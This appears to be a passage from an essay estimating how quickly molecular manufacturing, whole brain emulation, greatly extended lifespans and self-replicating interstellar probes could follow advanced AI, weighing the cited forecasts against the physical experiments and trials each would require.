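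All three steps need laboratory work. Many of the tests could be short, because a microscope tip can place an atom in minutes, and simulations could rule out many designs before testing. The published estimates are a year or two, from Cotra, and five years, from *The future will be weirder than that*. If each round of tests took a month, Cotra's estimate would allow 12 to 24 successive rounds and the five-year estimate about 60. Neither estimate comes with a list of the experiments, so there is little reason to prefer one to the other.

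### Whole brain emulation

Brain emulation is the best-studied of these technologies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. A language model that has learned from someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

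To simulate a brain, researchers have to record how its neurons behave, map how they connect, and run a model that combines the two. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that equipment can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as it could 25 years ago. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that no method has yet captured every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

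The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to roughly $100 billion.

A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it, however. Biologists have had the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, for nearly four decades and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. They do not know which molecular details matter, or exactly how connections change as an animal learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that detailed scans destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections change over several days. An emulation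 with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, estimates when brain emulation would arrive without advanced AI. If emulations of small brains succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses how long the work would take if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, and lists the physical steps.

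| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Experiments on how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and check at least one mouse brain | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

Each batch of neurons for the experiments has to grow for one to three months. Scanning a human brain within a year would need about 16,000 microscopes and at least 1,000 laboratory workers or robots, and scanning it in three months would need four times as many. Chemical preparation takes several weeks no matter how many machines are used. Because the steps mostly have to follow one another, the essay estimates that they would take about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time, and could easily take more than a year.

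This is the sort of estimate that Epoch AI asks for, and it is very useful because a biologist could dispute each line. It probably allows too little time for checking the result. According to the essay, emulations would likely run at no more than about five times the speed of a living brain. Even at that speed, researchers would need two years to check whether an emulated person stayed recognisably the same over ten years of life, and they would have to start again if they found a fault.

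The scanner many people imagine, which copies a living brain without harming it, may be physically impossible. It would have to extract petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of detail from deep inside the tissue, and according to the essay, no known signal can carry that much without damaging the tissue. If so, the first person emulated would have to die or already be dead.

### Greatly extended lifespans

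Forethought names drastically longer healthy lives as a possible result of rapid AI progress but gives no date. Amodei gives one in his essay on the compressed century, where he suggests that human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He considers this on trend because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. The comparison is weak, since much of that rise came from fewer children dying, and the longest life on record is still 122 years.

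Greatly extending lives would require a way to slow or reverse ageing itself, because curing diseases one at a time would not be enough. An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles about every eight years, so a treatment that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. Adding 80 years would require halving the risk ten times, to about a thousandth of its current level.

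Biologists can slow aging in some animals. A change to a single gene doubles the lifespan of *C. elegans*, and the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by around 10% in a 2009 study. Results take much longer to get in longer-lived animals. Two American laboratories began testing low-calorie diets in monkeys in the late 1980s and reported conflicting survival results at least twenty years later.

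Researchers still need to learn which kinds of damage cause ageing, how to repair them throughout the body, and which early measurements reliably predict a longer life. AI could do much of the analysis, but researchers would still need to test the repairs in animals and then in people. The brain may be the hardest organ to repair, because doctors cannot simply replace old neurons if the connections between them hold a person's memories.

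How long the final trial takes depends on how the goal is defined. If the goal is for someone to reach 150, a trial with 70-year-old patients would take 80 years. If the goal is to give 70-year-olds the death rate of 40-year-olds, which means lowering it from about 2% a year to 0.2%, two years could be enough. Among 10,000 treated people, about 40 would die in that time instead of 400, a difference too large to be due to chance.

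If a treatment had a dramatic effect, researchers could confirm it within a few years of the treatment reaching patients, though they wouldn't know for decades whether the benefit lasted. Such a treatment is therefore conceivable within ten or fifteen years of advanced AI if the biology turns out to be simple enough, but nobody could prove in that time that it lets people live to 150.

### Interstellar probes

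Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the best-known study of self-replicating probes. As Epoch AI describes it, they took a probe design from the 1980s, added a procedure for taking planets apart for materials and energy, and worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. They made no explicit assumptions about AI, so "decades" is not an estimate of the time from AI's arrival.

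Energy is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10^19 joules, a little over 2% of the energy the world uses in a year. Accelerating it to 90% of the speed of light takes nearly a fifth of the world's annual energy use. An economy that had doubled several times could supply this much, although a real launcher would need more because it would waste much of the energy.

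Building the probe is the larger problem. It has to survive collisions with dust at enormous speed, slow down at its destination, and then rebuild an industry from rock and sunlight. Binder's automated economy can copy itself in about a year, but it consists of 398 sectors, including chip factories, spread across a continent. Nobody has shown how to fit the equivalent into a probe. Engineers could test most of the parts on asteroids in the solar system, but each round of testing would include months or years of travel. Molecular manufacturing might make the probe much smaller, but the probe would then have to wait for that technology.

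Cotra and *The future will be weirder than that* give the same dates for spacecraft as for nanotechnology. Those dates can apply only to a craft that is ready to launch. Epoch AI's definition requires the probe to land and make copies of itself, and the nearest star is 4.2 light years away. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about eight and a half years to get there, and its first signal would take another four to return, so nobody on Earth could know that it had worked until almost 13 years after launch. Even at the speed of light, the wait would be more than eight years.
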